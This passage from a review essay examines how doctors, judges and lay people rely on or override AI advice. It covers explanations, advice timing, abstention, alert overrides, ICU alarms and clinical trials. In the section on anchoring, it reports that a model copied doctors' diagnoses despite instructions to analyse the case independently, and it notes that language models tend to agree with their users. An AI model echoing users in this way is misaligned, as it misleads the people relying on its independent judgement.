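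Lack of realism affects the wider literature too. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026), Muhammad Raees and three colleagues reviewed 56 studies and argue that research on reliance has largely neglected to reproduce realistic decisions. This weakens the evidence for and against supervision by doctors equally. A doctor with a real patient might check the AI more carefully than a volunteer would, or be more reluctant to give up her own opinion.

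The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors and not replace them, or in the College's words, "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. This can be defended as a view about who ought to be responsible, regardless of how accurate doctors and AI are. But the claim that patients do better with a doctor in charge needs evidence, and the pooled experiments count against it where the AI is clearly more accurate.

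Two of the people who wrote the essay have a financial stake in AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to check whether they chose their studies fairly. The essay's argument relies mostly on a meta-analysis by researchers at MIT, which anyone can examine separately. The professional bodies also have an interest, since their members would lose work to an AI that needed no supervision.

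### Choosing an arrangement for each task

The essay and the professional bodies argue about medicine in general, but the AI's advantage varies between tasks. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose choosing an arrangement for each task, based on how accurate the AI is relative to the doctor and how much their errors overlap. The four arrangements are human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

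If one partner is far more accurate, the other has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. This is why either the doctor or the AI may be allowed to dominate. Based on the October scores, the AI would diagnose very hard cases if the only alternative were a generalist working alone.

When the two are about equally accurate, the overlap between their errors matters more. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right about 85% of patients on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 255 patients in 1,000. About 128 of the AI's 150 errors are among those disagreements, so a hospital could catch most of them by having a second doctor examine only the disputed cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the two disagree about only 102 patients, and those cases include 51 of the AI's errors. The doctor makes the same mistake in the other 99,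 so to find any of those, the hospital would have to review some cases on which both agree.

A hospital that estimates accuracy and overlap from doctors' unaided diagnoses would have to repeat the estimates after each major change to the AI, since a newer model could change which arrangement suits a task. These two measures also don't account for how much harm each kind of error does. A less accurate doctor may still be worth consulting if she catches the AI's most dangerous mistakes.

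### Judges who beat the algorithm

Averages over many people can also hide the few who override well. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, one bail judge in ten made overrides that beat the algorithm. The study covered 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), so this group had only about six members.

There is some evidence that those few judges succeeded through more than luck. When the researchers gave a statistical model extra information, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges may therefore have picked out relevant facts from information that distracted their colleagues. This would be a reason for a court to give override authority to individuals with a good record rather than to everyone of a certain rank. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because it comes from about six such judges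 in one city.

Bail and sentencing also differ from diagnosis because accuracy is not the only aim. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from it, which limited some of its harms and some of its benefits. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in release grew. Counting overrides would not reveal the difference between what happened in the two states.

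The algorithm's recommendation may be a poor standard for judging human decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from a randomised trial in which judges received a pretrial risk score in only some cases. The results suggest that recommendations based on the score may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who released more people than the tool advised might have been correcting it.

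### Where experts still have the edge

AI does not perform best on every task that needs expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

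The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 probably did worse than other researchers and may not have done better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

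If these figures were accuracies, and the errors independent, a researcher who disagreed with Fable 5 would be right about 69% of the time and should usually override it, unlike the generalist who disagrees with MAI-DxO. But the test's only correct answers are the researchers' own preferences, so a model with better judgement than theirs would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them. A reader of *TASTE* also commented that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. To learn whose judgement is better, somebody would have to carry out both the chosen and the rejected proposals and compare the results.

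## Experiments on how advice is presented

In separate trials, doctors gained much more from CORA, which showed them a complete answer, than from GPT-4, which they had to question. The trials also differed in other ways, so presentation may not fully explain the gap, but several experiments have deliberately varied how advice is presented.

A new design can raise the adoption rate, the resistance rate or both. A design that only makes people more willing to follow the AI raises adoption and lowers resistance. Such a design can still improve accuracy if the AI is right in most disagreements, but people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

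### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors the same written cases as the 2024 trial of GPT-4, but this time wrote detailed instructions for the AI. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using their ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise them.

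Doctors averaged 85% with the AI's opinion first, 82% with it second and 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 90% in the paper's abstract is apparently the median, which is less comparable with the other scores. The doctors therefore closed 83% of the gap with the AI when its opinion came first and 58% when it came second, compared with about 11% in the earlier trial.

Everett and colleagues credit their design, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. But the doctors also differed between the trials. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and all of them watched a live demonstration. The 75% is also the score for doctors' first answers, before they received a second opinion, so part of their gain could come from looking at the case again.

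The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). In that second group, the AI's opinion improved this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The scores do not show how doctors responded when the AI was wrong, so they provide no adoption or resistance rate.

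### Anchoring in both directions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's opinion is more persuasive before the doctor has formed one. This could explain the higher scores on final diagnoses, but it would also make wrong opinions more persuasive.

The researchers also found anchoring in the AI. When doctors answered first, the model received their answers along with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI had not received a doctor's answers.

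This makes agreement between doctor and AI weaker evidence that their answer is right. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate doctor and a 90% accurate AI with independent errors, an answer they share is right 97% of the time. If the AI switched to the doctor's answer in a third of their disagreements, a shared answer would be right 90% of the time, and the doctor would lose a third of her chances to be corrected. Software could prevent this by running the AI without showing it the doctor's answer and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

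### Advice on request or after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice on a simpler task. Online volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition system that was right 92.5% of the time. Three experiments compared help shown alongside the photographs with help shown only on request or only after a disagreement. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of them.

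When advice was available on request, people asked for it on 27% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested than advice that appeared automatically. On the other pairs, they saw neither the AI's mistakes nor its right answers. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The experiment with advice after a disagreement gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the errors as shares of all decisions.

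| Error | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | Not possible | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People who saw advice only after a disagreement adopted it in 59% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 84% of the cases where it was wrong. When advice appeared, they were less likely to reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. But they ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often (2.8% of decisions against 2.1%), because they had sometimes already made the same mistake and, without a disagreement, had no prompt to reconsider. Only three pairs in every 40 had a wrong prediction, so the results for wrong predictions are based on few cases.

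With either arrangement, people made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. For an AI this accurate, a design that makes people more sceptical therefore addresses the less common error. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may still suit high-risk work such as passport control, where scepticism is more valuable. Whether it does depends on how much harm each kind of error causes, because a border officer who rejects a correct warning of a mismatch lets an impostor through.

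### Explanations

An explanation should help people judge whether advice is right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

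| Form of advice | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Accuracy of the AI itself | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (could be chance) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was right.)

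Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often, so the reasoning may have raised adoption without lowering resistance. However, these percentages are not true adoption and resistance rates, because the radiologists gave no answer before seeing the AI's.

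The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped the doctors even if they had ignored the reasoning. Doctors' advantage with step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. It disappeared when the analysis included only patients for whom the AI was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. For these patients, doctors were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list.

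The result for the list is more striking because doctors often write such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the AI made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been harder to spot.

Explanations that mark parts of an image have a weaker record. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from an AI that they had deliberately biased by characteristics such as old age and obesity. According to *An Exploratory Study*, a test of language models on urology images, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. Image explanations did not undo the harm, though in principle they could have revealed that the AI was relying on the wrong part of the image.

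The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas that prediction was based on. The gain from highlighting was not significant. In the face-matching study, showing people a similarity score for the two faces brought no benefit either. People who requested the score then followed the AI less, even when it was right, apparently because they already had doubts when they asked.

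All this is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues, in which explanations made no measurable difference on average. An explanation can also persuade people to make the wrong decision, as CORA's citations seem to have done.

### Adapting to the user's trust

People who distrust an AI and people who trust it too much may need different explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a system that adapts to how much the user trusts it. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered school science questions, while doctors chose between four diagnoses. The doctors were right 74% of the time without advice, and the simulated AI was right 71%.

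The doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Among both doctors and lay people, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of correct advice, and the opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Neither increased the other error by as much. Always giving supporting reasons worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

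Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with lay people and a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was low, the adoption rate was 35% without the added reasons and 56% with them. When trust was high, the resistance rate was 44% without the counter-arguments and 58% with them. These results are some of the better evidence that a design can improve both rates, though each condition had only 30 people.

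They also tried pauses, but only with lay people answering science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final choice reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help. (The message was also untrue, because the system did no extra reasoning.)

This system would be hard to copy in a hospital. Doctors would have to rate their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason had little success inferring trust from behaviour. Unlike the participants, doctors also seldom learn the right answer immediately. And if an AI is much more accurate than its users, high trust is justified, so arguing against its advice could do more harm than good.

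A much simpler approach is to give people a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reported three experiments in 2026 using an invented diagnostic task, found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. Earlier work found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a warning may weaken the bias without removing it. Hospitals would also need to check that warnings do not make doctors reject good advice.

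### Learning which kind of help to give

A system can also learn from experience when to give advice. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built one to help people choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. They first recorded 142 people making these choices with randomly selected kinds of help: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request or no help. From these records, the system learned which kind tended to produce right answers, given the AI's confidence, the person's apparent knowledge and how much that person enjoyed thinking hard.

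In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those using the system were more accurate than those given any fixed kind of help. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that in many cases the person and the AI together also did better than either alone. A version designed to teach people the task produced a clear improvement only in the first experiment, and only among people who did not enjoy hard thinking. Those people also seldom asked for optional help, which is a disadvantage of giving advice only on request.

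The system succeeded on a single invented task, and it needs a record of which decisions turned out right. It may also need retraining as people's attitudes change. Srinivasan and Thomason raise this objection to a similar system, described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, which learns what kind of support suits each person. They argue that experience with an AI changes how much people trust it, and therefore how they respond to the same support later.

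### Advice on only some cases

In a method called learning to defer, developers train a model to estimate whether it or a person is more likely to be right about each new case, and to hand over the cases where the person is. They train it on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer.

Suppose again that the AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the doctor for 800. For 200 patients with poor scans, the AI is right for 120 and the doctor for 150. For the other 800, the AI is right for 780 and the doctor for 650. If the AI decides those 800 cases and leaves the 200 to the doctor, together they will be right for 930 patients. That is 30 more than the AI alone, and the doctor does not have to guess which individual answers are wrong.

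Everett and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, who trained a model to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. Their method made the model most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and taught it when to defer to them. A system that only advises can use the same idea by withholding advice when it is unlikely to improve the person's decision. According to Buçinca and colleagues, two other research groups have achieved complementarity with such systems.

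A system that withholds advice on some cases needs records of what people decide without it, and a new version of the AI may be stronger on different cases. Users also need to understand why the AI gives no advice. A silent alarm suggests that nothing is wrong, but an AI may stay silent because a case is difficult. A doctor who took this as reassurance would be less careful in the cases that most needed her own judgement.

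Withholding advice also changes how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The AI told the other group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

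| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Those who rated their financial skills highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among other participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was significant. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice among the self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later if they always received advice, but rose from 61% to 67% with abstention.

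Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that judging every recommendation is tiring for people who trust their own judgement. These participants reported less mental effort with abstention, but in the statistical analysis this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the rest of the effect remains unexplained.

The advice was always right, so the experiment could not measure resistance to wrong advice. Some acceptance was not useful, because each problem had two equally good answers and the AI recommended the second to anyone who had chosen the first. But the self-rated experts also gave more right final answers with abstention, which suggests that at least some of the extra acceptance helped them. These experts were people who considered themselves good with money, and doctors with years of training may respond differently.

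An AI can also narrow the choice without recommending a single answer. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about controlling wildfires. The AI selected a set of possible actions, and the player had to pick one. Players have to keep thinking because they cannot just copy the AI's answer. But if the set leaves out the right action, even a player with good judgement cannot choose it.

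### Tiered alerts and the right recipient

Prescribing software can tier its alerts, so that the most severe ones look different from minor ones or are the only ones that interrupt the doctor. It can also give prescribers and pharmacists different alerts, which is called role tailoring. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed studies from 2007 to 2017 that reported how often prescribers accepted alerts of different designs. Role tailoring was the most successful method.

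The acceptance rate can rise even if doctors respond no better to each alert. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, of which 10 matter, and accepts 8 of those 10 and none of the rest. Her acceptance rate is 8%. If the software sends 80 of the unimportant alerts to a pharmacist, her rate rises to 40%, but she still misses two that matter. She has gained time and may become more attentive, but the acceptance rate alone cannot show either benefit. The hospital also has to count the pharmacist's time and any important alerts that the software misdirects or puts in a low tier.

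Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* asked for more relevant and personalised alerts. Some had seen patients miss doses or receive drugs they were allergic to. They described failing to notice some alerts and only skimming others. Tiering alerts by severity could help a doctor notice the severe ones, and routing reduces the number she has to read.

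### Repeated results and single studies

The best-supported finding is that explanations do not reliably help people tell right advice from wrong. This has held for both doctors and lay people, and for several kinds of explanation. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning works better than other formats comes from a single trial in which the AI's accuracy also varied.

Several research groups have found that people do better when a system gives advice selectively. Ranking or grouping alarms by priority also helped in simulations of a chemical plant and a pipeline, which makes it more plausible that it would help in hospitals. Many studies support tailoring advice to the user's role, though their evidence is mainly how often people accepted the advice.

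The effect of when advice appears is less certain. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a view and hardly helped afterwards. This fits the better final diagnoses in Everett's trial, but the face-matching experiments found no overall advantage for early or late advice.

Trust-based explanations worked in several experiments, all by the same two researchers. The evidence that pausing helps when trust is high comes from one of those experiments. The evidence that abstention affects self-rated experts comes from one main experiment and a small pilot that found an effect in the same direction. The finding that an AI anchors on a doctor's answers comes from 58 cases that researchers examined only after noticing the problem. However, other research has also found that language models tend to agree with their users.

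## Hospital records of ignored and accepted alerts

Most experiments on how to present advice last an hour or two, and the participants know someone is studying their choices. Hospitals have records of ordinary work because their prescribing software logs each alert and what the doctor did next. These logs cover millions of prescriptions.

### How an override enters the log

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against a set of rules and the patient's record, including other medicines, allergies, age and kidney tests. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or keep it and give a reason, often picked from a list. The software logs a kept order as an override.

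*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors' two most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Other reasons pointed to faults in the record. The patient may not have the listed allergy, or may have stopped taking the other drug in a flagged interaction. In these cases, the software has applied a sound rule to false information.

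The log can also undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors changed an order after an alert and later re-entered the original prescription. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looked only at the doctor's immediate response would record these alerts as accepted.

Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judge whether an override was appropriate by writing criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines, and then reading the patient's chart. Two reviewers judging the same override nearly always agree, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). But each research group writes its own criteria, so two groups could still reach opposite verdicts on the same override.

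### Which overrides were appropriate

Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 2 million medication orders for outpatients in the US between 2009 and 2011. The software produced 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. The researchers reviewed 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% to be appropriate.

The table lists the main types of alert. The last column is the share of alerts that prescribers overrode multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

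| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Substitute from the approved drug list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with nearly all of the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. Each percentage in the third column is based on only part of the sample of 600, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

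Nanji led a later study at a 793-bed hospital. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors there overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate. Only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate.

Other hospitals had very different results. Across the 23 studies in the 2020 review, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interactions alone, that share was 0% in one intensive care unit and 84% in another study. The hospitals had different patients and alert rules, and the reviewers used different criteria. These differences probably explain more of the variation than doctors' skill does.

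*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Only five of the 44 included studies examined patient outcomes. Five studies in the 2020 review also looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug events where doctors had overridden alerts inappropriately.

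Nearly all this research examines overrides, so it can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. If a doctor withholds a useful drug because of a mistaken alert, the log shows an accepted alert and nobody reviews the chart.

### When a 90% override rate is good practice

Suppose that three clinics each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900 of them.

| Clinic | Alerts that matter | Of these, accepted | Of these, overridden |
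|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 600 | 100 | 500 |

The doctors in clinic A read every alert and make no mistakes. The doctors in clinic B dismiss nine in ten alerts without reading them, so they miss nine in ten of the important ones. The doctors in clinic C accept only important alerts, but they override 500 others that they should have accepted.

If clinic C knew that its alerts had a positive predictive value of 60%, it could tell from its override rate that staff were overriding important alerts, because there were 600 important alerts and only 100 acceptances. Clinics A and B have the same predictive value, 10%, and the same override rate, so only a chart review would distinguish them.

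The clinics also need different remedies. Clinic A could remove or redirect most of its alerts, which would save its doctors time without changing any prescription. The same change might help clinic B if its doctors don't read alerts because there are too many. In clinic C most alerts are useful, so removing them would do harm. The hospital should instead find out why doctors there reject them.

### Measuring alert fatigue

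*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that reported how it measured alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as its measure, which captures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

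Ray and colleagues argue that the pattern of overrides can help show whether fatigue causes the inappropriate ones. Doctors who dismiss alerts indiscriminately should override all types at similar rates. If the rates differ widely, doctors are choosing which alerts to override, and any mistakes may come from misjudging a particular type. In Nanji's outpatient study, the rates ranged from 24% for one type to 85% for another, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Many prescribers may have underestimated the danger of giving a normal dose to someone with weak kidneys. A clearer alert might correct that misjudgement better than showing fewer alerts overall.

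Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish clinic A from clinic B, but someone would have to read charts repeatedly to judge which responses were appropriate. A hospital that has used alerts for years may also have no baseline from before its doctors grew tired of them.

Interviews give some idea of what doctors think of alerts. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners, mostly in Britain. The doctors valued alerts as a check that they had missed nothing, particularly when busy. They complained that there were too many, that some were inaccurate or irrelevant, and that those requiring a response interrupted their work. Some doctors doubted themselves after ignoring an alert.

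### Alarms in intensive care

A doctor meets a prescribing alert only when she writes an order, but a bedside monitor can sound at any time. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. (AHRQ's example of more than 2 million alerts in a month appears to come from this study.)

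Four nurses with research training then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. They compared each one with all seven available heart tracings and other signals, such as blood pressure. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's arterial pressure was still pulsing. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Another 168 were true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, but only about 12 of these episodes (7%) lasted long enough to need treatment.

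The hospital's settings caused some of the excess alarms. The manufacturer had set the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, to appear as a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to beep. A patient whose heart was always in that rhythm could set it off repeatedly, although the staff already knew. In other cases, the monitor misread a weak signal in one tracing while another clearly showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the tracings and sound the atrial fibrillation alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

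The international standard for medical alarms defines an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or reverse a decline in the patient's condition. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites research in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. The rest include false alarms and nuisance alarms, such as those for brief episodes of ventricular tachycardia.

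Hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alarms by adjusting the limits to each patient and adding a short delay, so that a momentary change makes no sound. *Noise in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that such programmes cut the number of alarms by 15% to 35% across 11 studies, and that staff became more responsive. Even a 35% cut from 187 alarms a day leaves about 122, or one every 12 minutes. If 11% of the original alarms were true and the programme removed only false ones, the share of true alarms would rise to about 17%.

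The evidence that fewer alarms lead to better responses is also thin. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, found only nine eligible studies, some of them local improvement projects or surveys. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue at the bedside and do not know exactly how it depends on the number of alarms. It is therefore much easier to prove that a programme made a ward quieter than to prove that nurses now respond when they should.

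### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A few researchers have also run randomised trials of AI advisories in clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them an AI assistant and left 51 without one, then followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days.

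The assistant used GPT-4o. It read the notes as the officer typed them and displayed green for no problem, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical concern, with advice. Officers did not have to ask for help, and they could ignore whatever it displayed.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure meant, for example, that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered from a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for the uneven spread of the groups across clinics and for differences between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible.

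Six experienced family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officers' decisions about the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

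These figures suggest a great deal of under-reliance, but outright rejection explains only part of it. Even if every full rejection and every full acceptance was unjustified, they would account for only 427 of the 716 decisions the reviewers faulted, so in at least 289 the officer must have taken some of the advice and left the rest. An override log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss or misclassify these cases. However, the reviewers were working from notes, and an officer may have had a reason she did not write down, such as the patient being unable to afford a test.

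In a separate sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the assistant. Officers could copy the assistant's text into their notes, so the written plan may have improved more than the treatment did. But many primary care patients recover whatever the plan, which would hide some of the benefit of better decisions. Agweyu and colleagues add that these clinics already audited their care closely, so the assistant might help more elsewhere.

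### Tools that doctors stop opening

An advisory that the doctor has to open can fail even if no one rejects its advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) summarised a trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks. One of two parallel units had the system and the other worked as usual. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

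Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. If that rate held, a doctor who began by using it for half of her patients would be using it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue for the overall decline, but the hourly effect alone cannot explain it. Doctors start each shift fresh, so tiredness within a shift would produce the same average use in the last week as in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the advice rarely changed what they did. The odds that they used the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose to use it where they thought it was worth the time. Even so, if doctors use the tool least when they are most tired, they will have its advice least often when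 they may be most likely to make mistakes.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an earlier rollout in the same Kenyan clinics, where use of an AI tool rose in nearly every clinic over three months. Staff used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations during that period, though use varied widely between clinics.

Advice can also help when it arrives as part of a task that staff must do anyway. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which nurses received AI advice while deciding how urgently each arriving patient needed care. The nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Such studies are still uncommon. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*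 found that only eight of 20 studies had tested a tool prospectively or in live use, and that some tools did worse in those tests than on past records.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Emanuel and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the video, and the doctor decides whether to act on them.

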